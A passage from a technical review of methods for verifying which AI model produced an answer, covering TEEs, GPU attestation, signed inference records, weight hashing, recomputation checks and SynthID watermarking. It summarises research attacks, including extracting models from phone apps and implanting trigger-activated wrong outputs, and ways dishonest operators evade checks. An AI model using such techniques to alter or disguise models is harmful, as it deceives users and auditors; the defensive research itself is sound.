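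AMD's SEV-TIO covers only the processor's half of the connection, so the accelerator has to supply the other half. The H100 findings may not apply to AMD's own accelerators or to Google's AI chips, called TPUs, because those have different firmware and different manufacturers' keys. Finding out what their firewalls hide and what their attestation covers would take separate studies.

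## Prototypes for phones, NPUs and accelerators without built-in protection

Most devices that run AI models have no equivalent of GPU confidential mode. Phones normally leave the NPU under the control of the ordinary operating system, and even the A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre GPU before the H100, has no protected mode. Researchers have built substitutes that differ mainly in what people must trust: the phone's processor, the accelerator, a time measurement, or mathematics that hides the model from the accelerator.

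### Models inside phone apps

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *THEMIS* that models without hardware protection can be extracted from phone apps. They collected 63,121 Android apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TFLite, Google's format for small devices. They extracted all 1,345 unencrypted models in these apps and 19 of the 21 encrypted ones. Encryption helped little because an app has to decrypt its model to use it, and the researchers could then copy the model from memory.

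They then altered the models and put them back. Of the 403 apps, 327 (81%) kept working and gave an answer the researchers had chosen whenever the input contained a certain pattern. One app reads out the value of banknotes for visually impaired people. When the pattern was in the picture, the altered version announced the wrong value for a 20-euro note.

The purpose of this hidden response was to let a developer prove that a stolen model is theirs. It is also called a watermark, but it marks the model, whereas SynthID marks the text that a model produces.

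This result is discouraging for model identity, because anyone with the app file could usually replace the weights and the app would run as before. One of the two causes of failure was that some apps detected they had been repackaged. Most of the models were under 30 megabytes and came from image-related apps, so the 81% figure may not apply to language models. Language models do share the underlying weakness, since they also have to be in memory in plaintext while they run.

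### Whole models in Arm TrustZone

Many phones already have a TEE called TrustZone. It divides the processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world for sensitive tasks such as managing keys. The normal world can't access the secure world's memory.

TrustZone was designed for small programs. It can protect only a few regions of memory, each a single continuous block, and a language model needs several gigabytes. The NPU also belongs to the normal world, so a model in the secure world has to run on the CPU. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two processors using Llama 3.1 8B and a 128-token prompt. Computation before the first token took 1.94 seconds on the NPU and 30.06 seconds on the CPU.

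Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, found a way to share the NPU between the two worlds. The full NPU driver has about 60,000 lines of code, too many to trust comfortably, so it stays in the normal world and handles scheduling and power. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the secure world and does only what a protected job needs. When the job's turn comes, the small driver takes over in a fixed order:

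1. It blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls and redirects the NPU's signals to the secure world.
2. It waits for any unprotected job to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected memory and starts the job.

If the driver opened the memory before the second step, an unprotected job could read the weights. The small driver also numbers the jobs, so the operating system can't repeat or reorder them.

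The weights are encrypted on the phone's storage, and only the model's program in the secure world can get the key. To save time, the program loads and decrypts later layers while the NPU computes earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on an Orange Pi, a small development board with a Rockchip 3588 chip. Depending on the model and task, the average wait for the first token was 5.2% to 28.3% longer than on an unprotected system that also loaded its weights in stages. Later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

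Wu and colleagues avoid the need for continuous blocks by using page tables, which translate software addresses into physical locations. A small monitor below the operating system removes the model's pages from the normal world's table, so ordinary software cannot reach them. The monitor also stops other devices from reading those pages directly. On a NanoPC-T6 board, the first token arrived 2.44 times sooner on average than in a TrustZone system that already used the NPU and staged loading.

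Wang and colleagues had rejected page tables, partly because the extra translation slowed ordinary apps by 2% on average and 9.8% at worst. Wu and colleagues reduce that slowdown by switching the protection off when no protected model is running.

Both systems assume that secure boot has started the right software, so they suit a phone whose manufacturer controls the start-up software better than a computer whose owner can replace it. Neither system defends against physical attacks. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so someone who can probe the memory chips can read the weights.

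They also don't protect the answer as it is delivered to an ordinary app. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the operating system can change the answer before the app receives it. The secure world would have to sign the answer together with the weights' hash to prove to someone else which model wrote it.

### Arm CCA and its missing accelerator

Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds realms, which are confidential virtual machines. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hardware checks which part of the system owns each piece of memory. The normal operating system can't read a realm's memory, and a realm and the TrustZone secure world can't read each other's memory.

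A CCA realm protects a model only while it runs on the CPU. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected computing for AI agents, CCA's attestation does not extend to the memory of a separate GPU. The research prototype ACAI extends realms to accelerators. On a server, CCA could also protect the CPU side of the system while a GPU with its own TEE protects the GPU side, much as AMD's technology works alongside the H100.

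### An NPU that doesn't trust its host

*GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich, puts the root of trust in the accelerator and treats the whole host as hostile. The team changed the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version with the same chip and the same main results for inference, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

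The Ascend has ordinary processor cores next to its cores for neural networks, and GuardAIn uses them for encryption and memory control. The model's developer and the customer each agree on a secret key with the NPU, here called K_M and K_D. The NPU proves that it is genuine with a key that the manufacturer stored in its fuses, and it reports its firmware version. A request then goes through these steps:

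1. The host copies the encrypted weights, kernels and prompt into the NPU's memory and sends the command to run the model.
2. The NPU removes the entries that let the host reach those parts of its memory. If this fails, the run stops.
3. The NPU checks that the host hasn't added, removed or reordered any kernels.
4. The NPU decrypts the model and prompt, checking their authentication tags.
5. The model runs, and the NPU encrypts the resulting logits with the customer's key.
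6. The NPU reopens the output area, and the host copies out the encrypted result.

The host therefore never has access to the plaintext. The NPU also rejects any output address that is already in use. Otherwise, a malicious host could specify the weights' address as the output address and collect the weights at the end.

The check on the kernels uses message authentication codes (MACs), short values that only someone with the right key can compute. For a model with three kernels B₁, B₂ and B₃, the developer calculates

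bᵢ = MAC(K_M, Bᵢ) and b = MAC(K_M, b₁ ‖ b₂ ‖ b₃).

The customer receives b and uses K_D to authenticate both b and the kernels' addresses in the NPU's memory. The NPU repeats the calculations and stops if any result differs.

This goes further towards establishing model identity than NVIDIA's attestation report, which covers only firmware and configuration. However, b covers the kernels and their order, while only the developer's key authenticates the weights. The developer can therefore swap the weights without the customer noticing, though the operator can't. For example, b can't distinguish Llama-2-7B from its chat version if both use the same kernels.

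The output also matters for watermarking, because the NPU returns logits and the next token has to be chosen elsewhere. A text watermark could run as an extra kernel before the encryption step, and b would then cover its code.

GuardAIn's measured overhead was tiny for large models. With 2,000-token inputs, it added 0.028% to the running time of an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million parameters, the overhead was 16% with 50-token inputs and 0.91% with 2,000-token inputs. GPT-Neo also took 50% to 71% longer to load, although the increase was only 0.17 seconds.

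The prototype runs one model for one customer on one NPU. A 13-billion-parameter model ran out of memory with inputs of more than about 2,000 tokens, and spreading a model over several NPUs would require much faster encryption between them. The host can also see the model's structure. Dhar and colleagues argue that even an operator with physical access can't break the protection, because everything entering or leaving the NPU is encrypted. This encryption covers the PCIe link, but the weights are decrypted in the NPU's memory, so the argument holds only if nobody probes inside the chip package. Their security analysis is informal and excludes side channels such as timing.

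### Connecting an ordinary accelerator to a TEE

GuardAIn needs the manufacturer's firmware. For accelerators without built-in protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which a TEE on the CPU takes exclusive control of the accelerator.

In one version, only the processor cores assigned to the TEE can access the accelerator. The TEE writes its inputs to a memory area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes its results to one that only the TEE can read. In the other version, the TEE is a whole virtual machine with the accelerator attached. This is simpler, but customers must trust the virtual machine's operating system and all its services.

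Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this bridge design "not airtight" because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. They say the accelerator also needs further protections, such as memory encryption and a way to disable debugging. Their white paper sets out principles for such a system but does not test one.

The unencrypted link is a serious gap if the operator has physical access, because someone who could alter its traffic could change the weights after the TEE had measured them. Relying on the hypervisor to enforce exclusive access is also a problem, since the operator normally runs the hypervisor. The CPU's attestation could still identify the program that loaded the weights, but an ordinary accelerator has no key to prove its own identity or firmware.

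Stronger ways of connecting a TEE to an accelerator tend to need new hardware. In *SAGE*, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) cite HIX, a research system that runs the GPU's driver inside a TEE but requires physical changes to the connection between CPU and GPU. Their own system works with existing hardware.

### SAGE and the timed checksum

SAGE establishes trust in an A100 GPU by measuring how quickly it completes a calculation. The verifier runs on the same machine in an enclave, a program protected by Intel's SGX. It loads a program onto the GPU and sends it a random challenge, which the program uses to compute a checksum of its own code. The verifier computes the correct checksum itself, compares it with the GPU's, and checks how long the GPU took.

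An attacker who alters the program will normally get the wrong checksum. Extra instructions could disguise the change, but they would take time. The program has to keep the whole GPU busy so that the attacker can't run them on spare capacity. Ivanov and colleagues worked out parts of NVIDIA's undocumented machine code to make the program fast enough.

Over 100 runs, the program took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation σ of 0.0009 seconds. The researchers set the limit at

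average + 2.5σ ≈ 0.4964 seconds.

With a single do-nothing instruction added to the program's main loop, the shortest time was 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. An honest GPU would also exceed the limit about 0.5% of the time and have to try again.

If the GPU passes, it and the verifier agree on a secret key. From then on, the program on the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key. The program checks the hash of the user's kernel and starts the kernel itself, so other software can't take over between the two steps.

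The precise timing result has a large qualification. An attacker might run altered code while computing the checksum of a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, which makes it harder to keep the GPU busy.

| Version of the program | Share of GPU's peak performance | Time on the GPU | Time for the CPU to check (AMD / Intel) |
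|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 99% | 0.49 s | 21.6 s / 102 s |
| Rewrites itself | 75% | 0.13 s | 10 s / 47 s |
| Rewrites itself, with an added inner loop | 100% | 12.4 s | 497 s / 2,337 s |

Ivanov and colleagues tested the extra instruction only on the first version, which lacks the defence against copying. The second version leaves a quarter of the GPU's capacity unused, and they consider the third too slow to be practical. SAGE therefore hasn't shown both protections working together with acceptable performance. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem with its knowledge of the hardware.

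SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of kernels that originally took more than about 14 milliseconds, not counting encryption. The percentage was higher for shorter kernels, which is a problem for language models because they launch many short kernels for every token. The test used a very small neural network, and support for common AI software such as TensorFlow remained future work.

SAGE also requires the verifier to know the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and it trusts the GPU's firmware. These assumptions are reasonable if the attacker is a remote intruder, but not if the attacker owns the device and can install a faster GPU, using the time saved to hide extra instructions.

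### Partial shielding

Partial shielding assumes that the accelerator can't be trusted at all. A small secret stays in the TEE, and the accelerator does the heavy arithmetic on disguised data. Some early systems kept only the most sensitive layers in the TEE. Many later ones disguise the weights, for example by shuffling their order, and keep the key secret.

The TEE also has to hide some of the numbers it sends to the accelerator. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by a matrix of weights W. The TEE adds a random mask r to the input, and the accelerator calculates

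W(a + r) = Wa + Wr.

The TEE then subtracts Wr to get the answer. If every mask is new and completely random, the accelerator gets no information about a. But calculating Wr takes as much work as calculating Wa, which is the work the TEE was meant to offload.

A common shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance, store the result of multiplying each by W, and combine them in random proportions for each request. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compared the two methods for Llama-3 8B on a server with an SGX processor and an A100.

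| | New mask every time | Ten stored masks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory needed in the TEE per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Estimated delay per layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Wait for the first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |

This shortcut breaks the protection because every mixture of the ten stored masks lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while the data has thousands of dimensions. An attacker who collects enough masked values can identify that space, filter out the masks and recover the secret shuffle. Saini and colleagues needed about 6 minutes per layer for Llama-3 8B and about 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. The reconstructed 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 under protection. Storing more masks, or choosing a random subset each time, only slowed the attack.

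The researchers ran these attacks on simulations of the published designs. For the attack on the weights, they used a version of TransLinkGuard with stored masks, arguing that it would be too slow without them. The finding doesn't affect systems that generate a new mask every time, but few people would use a system that takes three minutes to produce the first token.

Wang and colleagues had already rejected partial shielding for phones on other grounds. Many of the schemes don't work with the compressed weights that phones need. Attackers can also use publicly available models to steal the hidden parts.

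A second attack by Saini and colleagues, on the systems Soter and TSQP, matters more for model identity. Both systems check the accelerator's results by mixing test inputs with real ones. The TEE already has the correct results for the tests, so it should detect an accelerator that returns false ones. However, Soter builds its tests from ten stored examples, and TSQP uses the same mechanism. Once attackers have identified the pattern, they can return correct results for the tests and change all the others. In principle, an operator could process customers' data with different weights and use the genuine ones only for the tests.

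## Prototypes that tie an output to a particular model

A GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and configuration. GuardAIn also checks the kernels but leaves checking the weights to the developer. A customer who wants to know which model produced an answer needs evidence that links the weights, the question and the answer.

### A signed record of one answer

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that produces this evidence on hardware already on sale, a server with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. The measuring software runs alongside the model in the confidential virtual machine. It hashes each job's inputs and outputs, and the processor's attestation system signs the hashes.

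The record of a single answer contains

h(q), h(M), h(T), h(r) and G,

where q is the query, M the model, T the tokenizer, r the response and h the SHA-256 hash function. G is the GPU's attestation token. Together they support the claim that r = M(T(q)), meaning that the tokenizer and then the model turned this query into this response. The prototype builds the record as follows:

1. Intel's TDX module, a trusted layer of software below the virtual machine, measures the machine's image and starts it.
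2. The host receives a request with a challenge, a value that shows the record is fresh, and saves everything to disk.
3. The virtual machine copies the weights, tokenizer and query into its protected memory and hashes them.
4. The model runs on the GPU, and the measuring software hashes the response.
5. The software passes the name of the operation, the challenge and the hashes to the TDX module. The processor combines them with the image's measurement and adds a MAC.
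6. The host carries the result to Intel's quoting enclave, a small protected program, which checks the MAC and signs a final report called a quote.

The host handles the files in step 2 and the report in step 6, so it could tamper with either. Changing the weights on disk would change their hash, because the software hashes them after they reach protected memory. If the host altered the report, the MAC would no longer match. The encrypted session that the virtual machine set up with the GPU at start-up ties the computation to the GPU described in G.

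### Checking an answer from Llama-3.1-8B

Suppose a customer has paid for Llama-3.1-8B and receives an answer with a quote. The customer, or an auditor acting for them, would check it like this:

1. Verify the quote's signature with Intel's certificates.
2. Compare the challenge with the one sent with the request.
3. Compare the measurements of the TDX module, the virtual machine's image and the GPU with trusted reference values.
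4. Hash the question and the answer, and compare the results with h(q) and h(r).
5. Compare h(M) and h(T) with the hashes of the genuine Llama-3.1-8B weights and tokenizer.

An operator who used a smaller model would fail the last check. An operator who added hidden instructions to the question before it reached the virtual machine, or changed the answer after it left, would fail the fourth check. A program altered to always report Llama's hash would have the wrong image measurement.

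The customer can't easily do the third check alone. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, the verifier gets reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, but Intel can't vouch for an image that an inference company built. An independent party has to inspect that image and confirm that it runs the same weights it hashes.

The record also has no separate entry for the temperature or the random seed, so it covers these settings only if the measured image fixes them. An operator could run a question ten times and deliver the answer it liked best, still with a valid record. To limit this, the researchers suggest challenges that expire, or a record of the whole chat session, which adds a hash of every question and answer so far.

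### What the records cost

The prototype's virtual machine had 32 virtual processor cores and 128 GB of memory. The table compares running times on the same protected machine with and without PAL*M, so it leaves out the overhead of confidential mode itself. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Model | One prompt, without / with record | 50-prompt session, without / with record |
|---|---|---|
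| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s / 43.3 s | 227.0 s / 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s / 40.6 s | 471.2 s / 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s / 29.9 s | 232.7 s / 249.4 s |

Nearly all the extra time went into hashing the weights. Llama's 15 GB took about 27 seconds, or roughly half a gigabyte per second. Hashing took only about one second longer for a 50-prompt session than for a single prompt, because the software didn't rehash the weights for each prompt. Producing the attestation took less than a second in both cases.

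Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead as less than 11% for common operations. That is slightly low, since their figure for the Llama session is 11.4%. They also calculate overhead as a share of the running time with a record, which is longer. Compared with the run without a record, the session took 12.8% longer, and the single prompt took almost three times as long.

A commercial service would probably hash the weights once, when it loads them, and keep them in protected memory to serve many customers. Each record would then take little longer than the attestation, but that is still most of a second, which is a noticeable delay for a short answer. The published tests don't include a busy server with many customers.

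### Following a model through its changes

The prototype can also link a compressed model to the original. It runs the compression inside the virtual machine and records the hashes of both versions, the type of operation and its settings. A verifier can then use this record and the record of an answer to trace the answer to a compressed copy of the genuine Llama. Making an AWQ-compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B took 813 seconds with a record and 774 without.

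Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, needs a different kind of hash. The training data may be too large for protected memory, and the software reads it from the untrusted disk in random order. An ordinary hash would depend on that order. PAL*M instead hashes each item dᵢ together with its position i and multiplies the results:

MSH(D) = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod p.

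Here h turns each item into a large number, and p is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any order, but the position numbers reveal whether the host has swapped two items. Each item takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. This made up at most 2.3% of the total time for fine-tuning, but 42.5% for calculating simple statistics about a large collection of books.

All these records depend on the processor's and GPU's keys staying secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues formally verified their protocol, but their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks.

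### Hashing weights on the GPU

Hashing at half a gigabyte per second is slow for models that can exceed 100 GB. Standard SHA-256 is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. Some servers also load weights straight from storage into GPU memory, so hashing them on the CPU would require an extra transfer.

A Merkle tree removes the long sequence. The software divides the weights into blocks B₁, B₂ and so on, hashes every block separately, and then hashes the results in pairs:

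leafᵢ = H(Bᵢ), parent = H(left ‖ right).

It repeats the pairing until one value, the root, is left. Changing any block changes the root. A GPU can hash thousands of blocks at once. After a change to one block, it recalculates only the path from that block to the root. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, Llama-3.1-8B has nearly two million leaves, but each path is only about 21 steps long.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built such a system for NVIDIA GPUs and compared it with ordinary hashing on a CPU. Their largest model, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. The fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. It needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL because it hashed the weights in place. A simpler version first copied the weights into one continuous block, so it needed as much extra memory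 as the model.

The top figure comes from SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which CPUs have special instructions, the speed-up was at most 30-fold on the main test GPU, an RTX A6000, and reached 52-fold on an A100. The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU hashed the file sequentially, although its 64 cores could have built a hash tree in parallel.

Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose a similar system in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They write that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes and that their GPU code reduces signing to seconds. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would be close to the hardware limit, because even a GPU with 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth needs a third of a millisecond to read a gigabyte. Their paper has no measurements under its performance results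 heading, so Gan and Ghodsi's results are better evidence on speed, though their models are much smaller.

The building blocks are becoming standard. NVIDIA has added SHA-2, SHA-3 and Merkle trees to cuPQC, its kit for GPU cryptography. Developers would still have to agree on the block size and tree shape, because a Merkle root doesn't match the ordinary hash of the same file.

### Between measurement and use

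An operator may be able to change the weights after they are hashed but before the model uses them, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Hashing the weights in GPU memory, where the model will use them, shortens this gap but doesn't close it by itself. Gan and Ghodsi assume that tampering happens only before the weights reach the GPU and that the person running the check is honest. On an ordinary GPU, a dishonest operator could overwrite the weights after the check or replace the hashing program with one that returns the expected hash.

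It is also easy to reopen the gap by accident. The sample loader in Spoczynski and Melara's paper reads the model file, hashes it on the GPU, and then opens the same file again to load the model into the host's memory. An operator could swap the file between the two reads, although Spoczynski and Melara say their design eliminates the gap. Their feature table lists tamper-proof verification and hardware attestation as future capabilities that depend on TDX Connect.

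PAL*M avoids the second read by hashing the protected-memory copy of the weights that the model will use. The encrypted link and the GPU's firewall are meant to protect the weights from then on. Hashing the weights on the GPU in confidential mode could also check them at their final location, and repeating the hash would catch later changes. Neither Gan and Ghodsi nor Spoczynski and Melara have tested that combination.

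### Where the correct hash comes from

The verifier also needs a trustworthy hash to compare with, which model signing can supply. The developer signs the hashes of a model's files, and anyone with the developer's public certificate can check the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) presents this as a basis for trust between model producers and users. NVIDIA already signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue and provides a command for checking a downloaded copy.

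These signatures protect the model on its way to the server, but an operator can verify a signed model, keep the successful verification result and then run a different model. The signature is evidence about an answer only when a record such as PAL*M's includes the signed model's hash.

### Assigned labels

Some designs give the model a name or code and attach it to the model's outputs. This label is easier to manage than a hash because it can stay the same when the model is updated. That also makes it weaker evidence of model identity, since the label depends on whoever attaches it, whereas a measured hash is computed from the weights.

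Intel's US patent 11,977,962, *Immutable watermarking for authenticating and verifying AI-generated output* (Cheruvu and Tarkhanyan, 2024), describes an edge device, such as a camera, that runs a model on the data it captures. A separate monitoring system receives the output with a digital signature and extracts a globally unique identifier for the model. It checks the identifier against a shared registry and rejects content without a valid one.

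This is a removable signature, not a watermark as the title suggests. If someone removes it, the monitoring system rejects the content, which is useful in a closed network of cameras. Outside such a network, the unsigned copy would look like any other file.

The patent's abstract puts the model on the edge device and the check on the monitoring system, but doesn't specify which component signs. How much the identifier proves depends on that component. To rule out a false identifier, a TEE would have to hash the weights and sign only when the hash matches the registered model's.

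*Machine learning model signatures* (Wu, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) puts the label in the output itself, by configuring a model so that the least significant bits of its output contain a code for its version or author. A recipient can read the code without access to the model. Putting the label there ties it more closely to the weights, because replacing the model would normally remove it. But rounding the output could erase those bits, and anyone who controls the output could write the same bits into it.

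### DeepAttest and the mark in the weights

A device can also check for a label in a model's weights to determine whether to run the model. *DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for makers of AI hardware who wanted to limit which models customers could run. The maker would sell approved models, each with a fingerprint for a particular device.

The maker adds the fingerprint by training the model further with an extra loss term that pushes selected weights towards a secret pattern. Large neural networks have many different sets of weights that work about equally well, so the extra training can leave the model's accuracy intact. The device's TEE stores the keys for reading the pattern.

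On the device, the TEE copies the marked weights into its own memory, extracts the fingerprint and counts the wrong bits:

bit error rate = wrong bits / total bits.

The model may run only if the rate is zero. A check starts when the operating system reports a change to the weights' memory or when a secure timer goes off. The timer is there in case an attacker controls the operating system.

Chen and colleagues used a fingerprint partly because TEEs had so little memory. An SGX enclave had 128 MB, while the image-recognition network ResNet-101 took up 189 MB. With a fingerprint, the TEE needed to read only the marked weights rather than load the whole model. They tested the design on a real SGX processor but had to simulate a GPU with a TEE.

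A fingerprint is weaker evidence of identity than a hash because it shows only that the marked weights still contain the right pattern, while a hash covers every bit. Chen and colleagues store the weights in shuffled order to make small, targeted changes harder to hide. An attacker who has taken over the operating system might also swap the model between two timer-triggered checks. The result of each check stays on the device, so DeepAttest can stop an unapproved model from running there but doesn't give a distant customer proof of which model produced an answer.

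### Key release as enforcement

DeepAttest blocks the wrong model from running. Key release similarly withholds the weights' decryption key from any machine that fails attestation, and the operator can't bypass this by editing a check. The developer's policy can cover the CPU, the GPU, the program and its settings.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* gives the example of a developer who licenses an expensive model to a customer to run on the customer's own servers. The customer stores the encrypted weights. A key service, which itself runs in a confidential virtual machine, sends the decryption key only to one exact version of the serving program with one specific set of launch arguments. Checking the arguments matters for watermarks because vLLM and NVIDIA's model server both load watermarking code through them.

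Identifying individual programs was harder than the company expected. The attestation covers only what a virtual machine contained when it started, but large services start more programs later. Two programs on the same machine therefore had identical attestations, and either could have requested the other's key. Confidential AI had to add a separate identity for each program.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem and describes another attack. An administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many companies use to manage programs across servers, can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and read its secrets. In the ENCLAVEX system, a small module in the virtual machine's operating system hashes the AI program. A key service checks the virtual machine and the GPU, then the program's hash, and only then sends the keys to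 that program. The module also turns off the functions that would let an administrator copy the program's memory. Running Llama-3.1-8B this way on an H200 was no slower than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

Key release alone doesn't stop the approved program from accepting other weights. If the program refuses any file that fails authentication under the weights' key, the operator can't prepare a substitute because they never see that key. The developer still can.

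Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the company that provides the service. Key release gives assurance to the owner but not to the user, who sees only a reply that may have come from a different model on a different server. The user still needs a signed record or an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested program.

### Recomputing the answer

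A verifier that has the same weights can also check a model without trusting the hardware that ran it, by running the same question on its own computer and comparing the results. The operator's attestation keys and physical access to the operator's server then don't matter. But the operator and verifier often get slightly different numbers even when both are honest.

The reason is rounding. The common 32-bit format for numbers, float32, keeps 24 binary digits of precision. Above 16,777,216 it can store only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to that number has no effect:

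(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216,

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

Both lines add the same three numbers. A GPU adds up thousands of products for each result and divides the work among many small processing units. Changing the GPU, kernel or batch size can change the order of addition, and therefore the rounding. The change in a logit is usually tiny, but it can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. The next step then starts from different text, and the rest of the two answers may be completely different.

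Hardware differences affect training too. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* shows that two GPU types can produce different weights from the same data order and random seed, so an auditor can't just compare the final weights. Comparing hashes of the logits to check a model's answer would also fail, because the smallest rounding difference changes the whole hash.

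Newer methods allow for small differences and look for large ones. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator saves a compact summary of the largest values inside the model as it runs. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and checks whether its values are close to those in the summary. It can process the whole answer at once, which is much faster than generating it token by token. The summary takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU.

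Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues' *DiFR* (2025) can work from the text alone. The operator and the verifier agree on the random seed for sampling, so an honest operator has little freedom over which token comes next. The verifier predicts each token with its own copy of the model and measures how far the operator's choice differs from the prediction. With 300 tokens, the method separated a model compressed to four bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A second version, which also uses compressed values from inside the model, reached the same score with two tokens.

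These are very good results, but an AUC isn't an error rate. Someone still has to decide how large a difference counts as cheating, and even a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would produce many false accusations in a service that checks millions of answers. A heavily compressed model is easy to spot, but a dishonest operator might be able to change the weights slightly and stay within the margin allowed for rounding.

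Seeded sampling could also reveal a missing watermark. If the verifier's copy of the model applies the watermark with the right key, the output of an operator who skipped the watermark would often contain different tokens from the verifier's. However, the verifier would need the secret key, which could then leak from the verifier as well.

Customers without the weights or the seed can check much less. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested ways to detect a substituted model through a commercial interface. Tests that used only the text worked poorly on compressed models and when operators used a cheaper model for only some requests. Comparing token probabilities worked better, but many services don't reveal them.

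For a secret model, an outside auditor would have to redo the computation without learning the weights. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the operator keep the full data and send the verifier only signed hashes. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a secure environment that both sides accept. The environment recomputes the work and releases only a result in an agreed format. The proposal relies on repeated calculations and cross-checks instead of trusted chips.

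Because the operator commits itself before it knows which answers the verifier will pick, it can't behave well only for the tests, as it could with the recognisable test inputs in Soter and TSQP. The number of checks can be modest. If a fraction f of the answers comes from the wrong model and each check is reliable, the chance of catching at least one in k random checks is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If an operator cheats on 1% of answers, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one cheat. But the verifier detects cheating only afterwards and can't tell the customer whether any particular unchecked answer was genuine. PAL*M can provide a record for every answer as it arrives, but anyone who steals an attestation key can forge those records. Recomputing a random sample of the recorded answers could expose a forgery that hides the use of a smaller model, because its results would differ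 from those of the model named in the record.

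## Where the watermarking step can run, and who can switch it off

Most text watermarks change only how the software chooses the next token, not the weights, so the same weights can produce marked or unmarked text. Anyone who controls that step can switch the watermark off. Proving that a server ran the right weights therefore doesn't prove that its answers carry a watermark.

### How SynthID marks a text

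Google uses SynthID's text watermark in its Gemini chatbot and has published the algorithm. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call the method tournament sampling. The model first calculates its probabilities for the next token as usual, and the software applies any temperature, top-k or top-p setting. The simplest version of the tournament then has four steps:

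1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key to get a seed.
2. From the seed, it computes a value g of 0 or 1 for each token. Without the key, these values look like coin flips.
3. It draws two candidate tokens at random, using the model's probabilities.
4. The candidate with the higher value wins. If the values are equal, the software picks one at random.

This tournament has one layer. With m layers, the software draws 2ᵐ candidates and plays knockout rounds, using a new set of values in each round. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 layers, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. Software can get the same result by adjusting the probabilities directly. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule for one layer:

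p_new(w) = p(w) × (1 + g(w) − r),

where p(w) is the probability of token w, and r is the total probability of all tokens with the value 1.

Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.5 each. If "big" has the value 1 and "large" has the value 0, then r = 0.5 and the probability of "big" rises to 0.75. If the values are swapped, it falls to 0.25. If both words have the same value, the probabilities stay the same. The four combinations are equally likely, so the probability of "big" is still 0.5 on average.

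Because of this balance, the watermark has little effect on quality. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the thumbs-up rate for marked and unmarked answers differed by 0.01%. The watermark also slowed a seven-billion-parameter model by 0.57%. Dropping the watermark saves an operator almost nothing, unlike switching to a smaller model, so the most likely reason to drop it on purpose is to hide where a text came from.

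To detect the watermark, someone with the key recomputes the value of each token in the text and takes the average. They don't need the model or the prompt. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

### How much text the detector needs

The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model has. Let c be the chance that both candidates in a one-layer tournament are the same token. If they are the same, the winner's expected value is 0.5. If they differ, the winner has the value 1 unless both candidates have 0, so its expected value is 0.75. Combining the two cases gives

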